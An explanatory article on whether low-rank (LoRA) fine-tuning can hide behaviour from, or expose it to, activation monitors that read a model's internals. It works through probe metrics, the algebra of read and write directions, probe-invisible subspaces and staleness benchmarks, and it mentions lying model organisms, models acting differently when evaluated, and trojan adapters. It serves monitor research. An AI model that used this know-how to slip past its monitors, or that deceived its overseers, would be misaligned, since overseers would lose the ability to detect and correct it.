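# Low-rank fine-tuning and activation monitors: can cheap updates hide or expose a model's behaviour?

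## What are activation monitors and low-rank adapters?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and flags safety concerns, such as a harmful request or a deceptive answer. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), is a fine-tuning update that takes little compute because it changes a model's behaviour by training only a tiny number of extra weights. AI companies now run activation monitors on deployed models, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train an adapter for it. An adapter changes the same internal state that a monitor reads, so it can make the monitor miss a behaviour or make a behaviour easier to find.

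### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token, and this vector is the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this sum the residual stream and usually read activations from it. The residual stream holds 3,584 numbers per token in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Tsatsos (2026) built detectors of harmful requests for these two models and others in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

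The simplest detector is a linear probe. A researcher runs labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, through the model, records the activation h at one layer for each, and fits a linear classifier to these activations. This produces a vector w, with one weight for each number in h, and an offset b. The probe's score for a new activation is w·h + b, which is the sum of each number in h times its weight, plus b. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the monitor flags the input. The vector w defines one direction in activation space, and the score changes only when h changes along that direction.

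A probe gives each token in a prompt a score, and the simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. They got better results by taking the highest-scoring token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) averaged over a sliding window of tokens so that one stray high score would not flag a whole conversation. Probes can also be non-linear, including small neural networks that read several layers at once. The term "activation monitor" covers all of these.

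One reason to read a model's internals is cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every conversation with a second language model of similar size could double the cost. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only one dot product per token. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyber misuse. In Anthropic's system, a linear probe screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also found that probes and text classifiers caught partly different things, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

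The other reason is that text sometimes does not contain the answer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), working with the safety group FAR.AI, compared two model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test detectors on them. Both models denied having a particular hidden goal, but one of them was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form. A non-linear probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Written reasoning can help a text monitor, but Hollinsworth and colleagues consider it fragile, because developers have several times accidentally trained models in ways that put pressure on what the reasoning contains. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) gives a further motive, which is that models sometimes behave differently when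 someone is evaluating them.

Text monitors still have one large advantage, which is that a text classifier can be moved from one model to the next, whereas a probe is fitted to the activations of one particular set of weights (Duan, 2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*). If the weights change, the old probe may or may not still work.

### How to tell whether a probe works

Researchers most often report AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. On XSTest, a prompt set that puts alarming words in both safe and unsafe requests, Tsatsos measured AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 for probes on four models, against 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the words of the prompt. On a second prompt set, the probes' AUCs fell to 0.669–0.840 and the text classifier's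 to 0.640. The probes therefore picked up something beyond wording, though on the second set one model's probe beat the text classifier by only 0.03.

AUC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a working monitor has to use one. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate at a fixed threshold, and chance is again 0.5. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of real positives that a probe catches when the threshold is set to wrongly flag a given share of negatives, often 1%. Even 1% is a lot in deployment, because a million harmless requests would produce 10,000 false flags.

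These numbers can diverge. For example, suppose a probe scores five harmless and five harmful prompts, and its owner sets the threshold at 2.5. An update to the model then shifts every score by the same amount.

| | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUC | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −3, −2, −1, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.9 |
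| Scores fall by 3 | −6, −5, −4, −3, −1 | −2, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.96 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Scores rise by 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.96 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.8 |

The ranking is the same in every row, with 24 of the 25 possible pairs in the right order, so AUC stays at 0.96. But after the downward shift, the monitor misses four of the five harmful prompts. Moving the threshold to −0.5 would fully restore its performance, but the owner would have to know to move it. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can hide the same failure if the evaluator picks a new threshold after the update, because the best threshold after the update works as well as the best one before it.

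Real probes behave like this too. When Tsatsos moved probes unchanged from base models to successors trained on another model's reasoning, AUC on the second prompt set changed by −0.015 to +0.042. But at the same threshold, the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 29–42%. A threshold can work as poorly on new data as on a new model. One that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in the second set.

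Deception probes show the same gap between ranking cases and flagging them at a fixed threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use tools under pressure, a linear probe for falsified claims reached an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the positive cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested a lie-detecting probe on model organisms. It had a median AUC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance, at the threshold they had fixed in advance. They also re-ran a 2025 deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and found that the released code set its threshold from individual token scores, although the described method used averages over whole responses. Correcting this cut recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 96% to 73.2%. It seems wise to distrust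 any claim about a monitor that rests on AUC alone.

### What a low-rank adapter changes

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Ordinary, or "full", fine-tuning adjusts every entry in them. In 2021 a team at Microsoft, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original matrix W and learning a small correction beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. The constant α scales the correction. With the common choice of α = 32 and a rank of 16, the factor α/r is 2.

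If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, A compresses each input from 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The model scales the result and adds it to W's output. This correction is always a weighted sum of B's 16 columns, so the rank is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change W's output. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

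The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. The adapter has 4,096 × 16 entries in B and 16 × 4,096 in A, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% of the full matrix. Training normally stores a gradient and some running statistics for each trained weight, often at higher precision than the weight itself. LoRA needs these only for A and B. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file saved for each new version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, at rank 4 and with adapters on only some of the attention matrices. A hundred customised versions would then take about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

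An operator can add BA to W once, a step called merging, and the resulting model runs as fast as the base model. Or the operator can keep the adapters separate and serve many of them from one copy of the base model. A company that does this may use one monitor for dozens of slightly different models.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned equally well, provided that the adapters covered all layers and had enough capacity for the data. For reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) decomposed the updated weight matrices into their component directions and strengths and found very different structures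 after the two kinds of training. A result about probes and LoRA may therefore not carry over to full fine-tuning.

Many of the experiments also use a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the updated model's output probabilities close to the original's. A common form is KL(p_base ‖ p_tuned), the sum over possible next tokens of p_base · log(p_base / p_tuned). It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. The penalty constrains outputs on the text where the trainer applies it, but activations can change as long as those outputs stay the same.

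### What "hide" and "expose" can mean

"Hiding" a behaviour from a monitor can refer to at least three different situations, and evidence about one settles little about the others.

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose, such as better instruction following, can unintentionally make a frozen probe less accurate. A frozen probe is fitted to the original model and left unchanged, but fine-tuning changes the model's activations. Duan tested this with rank-16 adapters, among other updates, and found that probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy. In such cases, the activations still contain the information, but the old probe no longer detects it as accurately.

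A probe can miss a behaviour that fine-tuning put into the model even if the probe is not stale. Cooney and colleagues built one model organism that treats the user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine forms when it translates into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked. They trained new probes on each organism, so staleness cannot explain the poor results. Another possible explanation is that some of the models were not lying. A false denial is a lie only if the model believes the opposite, and the researchers found limited evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of open-weight model organisms. A probe that detects no lie in one of those models may therefore be correct.

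Finally, a developer can train a model on the probe's own score, usually in the hope of making the model safer. Unlike routine fine-tuning, this directly optimises the quantity that the monitor measures. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) updated a LoRA adapter to lower a probe's harmfulness or dishonesty score, with a KL penalty to preserve the model's other abilities. With a frozen probe, the score improved but much of the unwanted behaviour remained. The behaviour itself improved when the researchers kept refitting the probe as the model changed.

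"Expose" can also mean several things. One is improving a probe. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained LoRA adapters together with a linear probe for invented names, dates and citations, and raised the probe's AUC on Llama-3.3-70B from 0.87 to 0.90. Another is reading the update itself. An auditor who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other and look for traces of what the model was trained to do. A third is self-report, where the auditor gets the fine-tuned model to describe its own learned behaviour.

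## How can a small weight change alter what a probe reads?

The smallest LoRA adapter has rank 1, and its effect on a linear probe takes a few lines of algebra to work out. A larger adapter's effect is a sum of these rank-1 effects, though later layers complicate the sum.

### Read and write directions

At rank 1, the matrix B is a single column b and A is a single row a. When the adapted weight matrix receives an input x, the adapter adds

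Δh = γ(a·x)b

to the output, where γ is the scaling constant α/r. The dot product a·x is one number. It is large when x points along a, and zero when x is perpendicular to a. The adapter multiplies the fixed vector b by this number, so a determines how strongly each input sets off the change and b determines the direction of the change. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) calls a the "read vector" and b the "write vector". The researchers trained rank-one adapters to produce a hidden payload when a trigger appears, and accordingly compared a with the trigger and b with the payload.

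Now suppose that the adapted matrix writes straight into the residual stream at the layer where a probe reads it. The old score is w·h plus the probe's offset, and the new score is w·(h + Δh) plus the same offset. The offset cancels when we subtract, which leaves

Δs = γ(w·b)(a·x)

with b again the write direction. The factor γ(w·b) is the same for every input, while a·x varies from input to input.

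For example, let γ(w·b) be −1. If a·x is 3 for every prompt, all scores fall by 3. This leaves AUC unchanged but makes a fixed threshold miss most positives, as in the worked table of the previous section. If a·x averages 3 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, only the harmful scores fall, and the two classes overlap more. If a·x averages 3 on harmless prompts and 0 on harmful ones, only the harmless scores fall, and the old probe separates the classes better. The loss in ordinary fine-tuning does not involve the probe, so training does not push w·b towards a particular value, and the scores drift as the formula describes.

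An adapter can also change how widely scores spread within a class. Writing k for γ(w·b), the average score in a class moves by k times the class average of a·x, and the variance becomes

Var(s) + 2k·Cov(s, a·x) + k²·Var(a·x).

Explaining the effect of real updates seems to require both the shift and the stretch. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes for harmful prompts and applied them to new releases and later training stages of public models. They then tried to reproduce the change in the false-positive rate by shifting and stretching the old scores of harmless prompts to match the new average and standard deviation. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90% of the 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73% for shifting alone. In the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved,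 it was that close in 17 with stretching and 9 without. The calculation uses scores from after the update, so it explains the change but cannot forecast it. These updates were also not LoRA adapters, though the arithmetic of scores is the same for any update.

At rank r, the adapter has r pairs of read and write directions, and the score changes by γ times the sum of (w·b_i)(a_i·x) over all r pairs. The change in the probe's score depends only on this sum, and the individual pairs have no fixed meaning. Flipping the signs of both a and b leaves a rank-one update unchanged, and at higher ranks many different choices of A and B give the same product BA (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026, *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*).

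### Perpendicular and nearly perpendicular changes

If w·b is zero, the score stays the same for every input, however large the change in activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) defines the "probe-invisible subspace" as the set of directions along which no probe in a given collection changes its score. For one linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions. For ten independent probes, it has 4,086. Later layers use the whole activation, so a change in the invisible subspace can alter the model's behaviour without changing the probe's score.

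A low-rank update's effect on a probe's score depends on the length of the activation change as well as its angle to the probe direction w. Almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to w, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012 with any given direction, but a long enough change can still affect the score. Shire and Kim also trained rank-16 adapters for Mistral-7B on Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and on HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain safety examples. They measured how the average activation of harmless prompts moved, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Multiplying the length of that movement by its cosine with the probe direction gives the movement along that direction, which is the part that changes the probe's score.

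| Training data | Steps | Length of the average shift | Cosine with probe direction | Movement along probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.0013 | −0.04 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 16.1 | −0.0030 | −0.05 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 59.0 | 0.0592 | 3.5 |
| HH-harmless | 400 | 23.3 | 0.0565 | 1.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | 0.0408 | 2.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 25.1 | 0.0460 | 1.2 |

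After 25 steps, the HH-harmless adapter had moved harmless prompts about 90 times as far along the probe direction as the Alpaca adapter had, even though a cosine of 0.0592 is a nearly perpendicular angle of 86.6°. The safety-trained adapters also disrupted the frozen threshold far more. PKU-SafeRLHF shows the same pattern and is the cleaner comparison, because some HH-harmless training conversations contained evaluation prompts. The cosines for the safety data in the table lie above the range that covers 95% of random directions (up to 0.035), while those for Alpaca look like chance. This makes some sense, because safety training changes how the model treats what the probe measures.

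Researchers usually standardise activations before they fit a probe, so the probe's weights apply to rescaled coordinates. Before computing w·b for an adapter, one has to divide each probe weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate. This rewrites the probe for raw activations without changing its scores. Without this step, a direction may look perpendicular to w when it is not.

### Why a low-rank update can move activations in many directions

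The formula so far covers a matrix that writes directly to the residual stream. In a transformer layer, these are the output matrix of the attention block (which moves information between tokens) and the "down" matrix of the MLP (the feed-forward block that processes each token separately). *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) calls them "residual writers". Other matrices, such as the MLP's "gate" and "up" matrices, affect the residual stream only through further computations inside their block.

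The trojan adapters in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* show what this does to the write direction. Each one adapts a single up matrix, with 5,120 numbers in a and 17,408 in b. Leaving out the scaling constant, the change that reaches the residual stream is

Δh = (a·x) W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ b)

where σ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate term σ(W_gate x) depends on the input, and it rescales every entry of b before the down matrix acts. Two prompts with the same a·x can therefore receive changes in different directions, even though the adapter has rank 1.

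An adapter several layers below the probe can also change the probe's score, but its effect first passes through attention, normalisation and non-linear functions. If the change is small, the score shifts by roughly γ(g(x)·b)(a·x), where g(x) replaces w and is the gradient of the probe's score with respect to the adapted matrix's output. If the matrix writes directly at the probe's layer, g(x) equals w. In lower layers, g(x) varies between prompts, so a write direction that has no effect on the score for one prompt may affect it for another. Ferry and colleagues also use input activations and backpropagated gradients to work out which low-rank changes detectably alter a model's outputs. Both their analysis and this approximation assume that the network responds almost linearly to the update.

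Adapters also usually cover many matrices. Qwen3-8B has 252 linear modules, so a rank-one adapter on all of them has 252 pairs of read and write directions. A rank-16 adapter has 4,032 pairs, close to the 4,096 dimensions of the model's residual stream. The rank limits the change to each matrix separately, but it puts no useful limit on the total change in activations.

It is less clear how many directions the activations move in. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied single-layer adapters trained on tasks where a model must apply what it learned well beyond the training examples. The researchers recorded the vectors that each adapter added on 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In nearly all pairs, the vectors lay along almost the same line, though the researchers left one backdoor task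 out of this comparison, and the pattern may not hold there. Such an adapter works much like adding a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by an amount that can depend on the input.

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained adapters of ranks 4 to 32 on the attention matrices of many layers of Gemma-2-9B and subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's. At rank 4, the average length of the difference grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. At rank 32, it grew from 22 to 331, so rank had little effect on how far activations moved. These are raw lengths, and activations themselves tend to grow with depth, so the relative change probably grew less. The change varied in every coordinate of the residual stream, but a change along a single direction can do that too, so this does not establish Prasanth K's claim that the change spreads over many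 directions. The singular values of the collected differences would have been better evidence. The paper's formula for the change, BAx, is exact only for one adapted matrix that writes directly to the residual stream, whereas the measured differences include the effects of all the adapted layers below.

### What a rotation costs

People often attribute a stale probe to rotation, meaning that the model still separates the two classes, but along a direction that has turned away from the probe's direction w. Duan suggests this explanation for LoRA updates but says the study does not explain which directions move. With some simplifying assumptions, we can calculate how much accuracy the probe should lose at a given angle.

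Tsatsos sets out the standard derivation. Assume that the scores of negative and positive examples follow two bell curves (Gaussians) with the same standard deviation σ, and that their averages lie d′σ apart. The number d′ is then the separation in units of the spread. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's is also Gaussian, with average d′σ and standard deviation σ√2. AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is

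AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

Next, suppose that each class forms a cloud in activation space with the same spread in every direction. The best probe then points along the line between the two centres. If the old probe makes an angle θ with that line, the distance between the centres along the old probe is cos θ times the full distance. The spread is the same along either probe, so the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation d′.

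Suppose a new probe on the updated model would reach an AUC of 0.93. The corresponding z is 1.476, so d′ is 1.476 × √2, or about 2.09. A 30° turn multiplies d′ by cos 30°, or 0.866, which lowers it to 1.81 and the AUC to Φ(1.278), or about 0.90. At 60°, cos θ is 0.5 and the AUC is Φ(0.738), or about 0.77. The last column below gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate under the same assumptions, with the threshold reset after the turn.

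| Angle | Share of d′ kept | d′ | AUC | Positives caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 2.09 | 0.93 | 41% |
| 15° | 0.97 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 38% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.81 | 0.90 | 30% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.77 | 10% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1% |

Small angles have little effect on the probe's performance because the cosine is nearly flat around zero. A 30° turn lowers AUC by only 0.03, though it reduces recall at a strict threshold by about a quarter.

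The starting figure of 0.93 has to be the AUC of a new probe trained on the *updated* model. If a rank-one update writes along a direction b perpendicular to the old probe, and harmful prompts have a larger a·x than harmless ones, the two class centres move apart along b, which turns the line between them. The old probe's AUC stays the same because movement along b doesn't affect its scores. If the old probe started at 0.93 and the line turned by 30°, the distance between the centres must have grown by 15%, and a new probe would reach about 0.96 if the clouds stayed round. The old probe keeps a share cos 30° of this larger separation, which equals the separation it had before. The angle therefore measures how far the old probe falls short of a new one, not whether the old probe has become worse.

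The assumption of round clouds is also wrong for real activations. Let the spread in the direction towards which the probe turns be m times the spread along the line between the centres. The share of d′ that the probe keeps is then

cos θ / √(cos²θ + m² sin²θ)

which equals cos θ when m is 1. For a 30° turn with m = 0.1, the probe keeps 99.8% of the separation and its AUC stays at 0.93. With m = 3, it keeps 50% and its AUC drops to 0.77, the same as for a 60° turn with round clouds.

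Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that this makes a large difference in practice. They trained probes for true and false statements on Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. They then tried to predict how well a probe from one dataset would do on another by comparing it with a probe trained on that other dataset. The ordinary cosine between the two probes explained 56% of the variation in AUC. A version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it explained 98%:

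cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which may be why it does better. It would probably also be the better guide after a model update, but Ying and colleagues did not test this, since they changed the dataset and kept the model fixed.

Tsatsos compared the cos θ prediction with real updates, though not LoRA updates. On models trained on another model's reasoning, old probes kept 6 to 16 percentage points more of the separation than predicted. On instruction-tuned models, they kept more than predicted in some cases and less in others. Probes that kept more probably did so because part of the turn was in directions that barely affect their scores.

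Besides rotating activations, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them, training can stretch and skew them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examined probes that had stopped working as a model continued training. Undoing the best-fitting rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Full recovery needed a further, non-rotational change of rank roughly 16 to 64. This rank describes the map between old and new activations and is not directly related to the rank of a LoRA adapter.

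### Intruder dimensions

So far the probe has been the point of reference. Another line of research compares the updated weight matrix with the original one, using singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD splits any matrix into a sum of read and write pairs:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v_i is a read direction, each u_i is a write direction, and the singular value σ_i is the strength of the pair. The read directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the write directions, and the pairs are ordered from strongest to weakest.

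In a paper first released in 2024, Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with every singular vector of the original. They called a new vector an "intruder dimension" if its cosine with every original vector fell below a set limit. This is possible even when the original vectors form a complete set of 4,096 directions, because a new vector can have a cosine of just 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them. LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics. Intruder dimensions also caused forgetting. When the researchers shrank the intruders' singular values after training, the model predicted text like its original training data much better and lost little accuracy on the new task.

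The 2024 work did not predict when an intruder would appear in a particular matrix. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, supply a formula for this. They multiply a trained adapter by a number s, which gives the matrix W + sγBA, and ask how large s must be before an intruder emerges. At s = 1 the adapter has the strength at which it was trained. The predicted threshold is

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

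where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the update, and θ̄ is the strength that a new direction needs in order to stand out from the existing ones. For example, if θ̄ is 3, γ is 2 and σ₁(BA) is 1, then s* is 1.5. The adapter as trained creates no intruder in that matrix, but one 50% stronger would.

The value of θ̄ comes from the original matrix alone. Xie and Alanwar start from an exact equation for the singular values of a matrix after a rank-one update, which involves the overlaps between the update and every original singular vector. They then assume that the update points in a random direction. The squared overlaps all become about equal, the remaining cross terms cancel on average, and the result depends only on the original singular values:

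φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σ_i²)

D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀)

Here p is the length of the matrix's shorter side, c is the shorter side divided by the longer, and z₀ lies slightly above the largest singular value. For a square matrix, c is 1 and θ̄ is 1/φ(z₀). An update of strength θ creates a new singular value at the z where D(z) = 1/θ². Above the largest original singular value, D falls steadily as z grows, so a solution beyond z₀ exists only if θ is greater than θ̄. The formula has no fitted parameters, but it requires choosing z₀. Moving z₀ across a wide range changed θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in a typical matrix of the main language models.

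Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models, with 9,840 scans of individual matrices. In each scan they raised s in small steps until an intruder appeared. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two in 82% of cases. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all of its matrices scores 83%, although that guess requires the scans to have been done already. The formula's more impressive result was separating matrices with intruders from those without at the trained strength, with an average AUC of 0.89. A variant that averages two ways of locating the top of the spectrum was within a factor of two in 98% of cases, and in 99.7% on six adapters that other people had trained. Real intruders tend to appear at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the basic formula predicts, partly because trained updates do not point in random directions.

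The formula also explains the contrast with full fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread each matrix's update over roughly 350 to 390 directions, and the strongest typically reached less than 1% of the threshold θ̄. LoRA concentrates a comparable update in at most r directions, but it does not always cross the threshold. At rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of the adapted matrices of Mistral-7B and in none of OLMo-2's. Halving the learning rate on Mistral cut the share of matrices past the threshold from 91% to 27%.

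Neither Shuttleworth and colleagues nor Xie and Alanwar tested a probe, so any consequence for monitoring is an inference. If a probe with direction w reads the matrix's output directly, an intruder with strength σ, write direction u and read direction v contributes σ(w·u)(v·x) to its score. A large σ can move the score a good deal, but only if neither w·u nor v·x is close to zero. The definition of an intruder does not determine w·u, because it compares u with the singular vectors of one matrix, while w comes from activations that sum the outputs of many matrices.

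An update that produces no intruders may still affect a probe. Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates of equal size and found that those aligned with a matrix's strongest existing directions produced no intruders at any strength. Such an update still changes activations, and it might affect a probe more than an intruder would if the probe relies on those directions. Full fine-tuning can also shift a probe's scores with hardly any intruders. Counting intruders is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe, although the new singular vectors may help an auditor find out what an adapter was trained to do.

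*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides the closest link between singular vectors and activations. It limits how far fine-tuning can turn the leading singular directions of the weights. In three models, this kept the average activations closer to those of the original model than ordinary fine-tuning did. Probes trained on the original model would probably keep working longer under such training, but the direction of the shift matters as well as its size. With the Mistral adapters, an average shift of 29 units barely changed the probe's reading, while a shift of 23 units in a slightly different direction changed it by more than 1.

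## Do existing probes keep working after ordinary fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a model often makes a frozen probe less accurate, but the drop varies a lot between studies. Duan found that small LoRA updates often made probes stale, while Tsatsos found that probes kept nearly all their accuracy through much heavier training. It is still unclear why the results differ, although the evidence counts against some of the simpler explanations.

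### The staleness benchmark

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for four monitoring tasks. The harmfulness monitor used labelled prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset. The privacy monitor detected personal information in a text. The high-stakes monitor distinguished high-stakes from low-stakes synthetic prompts on the same topics. The "refusal-compliance" monitor used XSTest and, despite its name, predicted whether a prompt was unsafe, not whether the model would refuse it. Each task had up to 1,000 prompts, with 30% reserved for testing. The probes read the last token of the formatted prompt at one of six layers, and each layer had five probes trained on different subsets of the data.

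Duan then applied the frozen probes to the models after each of twelve updates. Five only quantized the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Three were rank-16 LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on refusals and other safety data, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter (a LoRA adapter trained on top of a quantized model), also trained on safety data.

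A "cell" is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. The benchmark has 2,520 cells, which don't cover every combination because three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen. Duan counted a "big drop" when AUC fell by at least 0.05, and an "operational failure" when it ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
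| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, so it makes sense that most probes keep working after it. Merging changes only the rounding and made almost no difference.

QLoRA looks worse than LoRA in this table. Duan attributes the extra damage to adapting a quantized model, but it may come from the training data. The LoRA figures average over three kinds of training data, while the QLoRA figures cover only safety data. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained both kinds of adapter on refusal data and found similar drops in the probes' AUC. On Qwen2.5-3B, AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.10 with LoRA and 0.09 to 0.10 with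 QLoRA. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell by 0.05 to 0.08 with LoRA and 0.05 to 0.06 with QLoRA.

The monitors differed more than the types of adapter did:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 28–31% |
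| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% |

The last column is calculated from Duan's counts. A third of each monitor's cells involve only quantization, which caused 16 big drops in total, and the ranges cover every way of dividing those 16 among the monitors. The often-quoted 57% for privacy probes includes these quantization cells, so it understates the effect of fine-tuning, which caused a big drop in more than four out of five cases.

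The AUC scale exaggerates some of these differences because, near 1, AUC falls only slightly even when a probe loses much of its separation between the classes. Under the Gaussian formula from the previous section, a probe that starts at 0.993 must lose about 35% of its separation before its AUC falls by 0.05, while a probe that starts at 0.848 must lose only 19%. Converting the median changes in the same way gives a loss of roughly 8% of the separation for refusal-compliance, 12% for both harmfulness and high-stakes, and 31% for privacy. This calculation is rough because it combines medians, but it suggests that privacy probes really are unusually fragile and that the other three are fairly similar.

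Duan suggests that privacy probes degrade because they rely on a narrow, superficial feature, and because some of the adapters retrained the model's handling of personal information. The second reason can't fully explain the drop, because privacy probes in a later set of tests lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under each of three updates, including training on safety data.

The number of cells also makes the benchmark look more precise than it is. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight adapters, four for each model, and cells that share an adapter tend to fail together. Duan's 95% confidence interval for the LoRA big-drop rate, 40% to 47%, treats the cells as independent and is therefore much too narrow. When Duan retrained the safety adapter with three random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024. That is small enough to rule out a single freak run, but it is still about two-thirds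 of the typical loss of 0.037. The benchmark also covers only two models, too few to show how much the results depend on the model.

### Has the information gone or moved?

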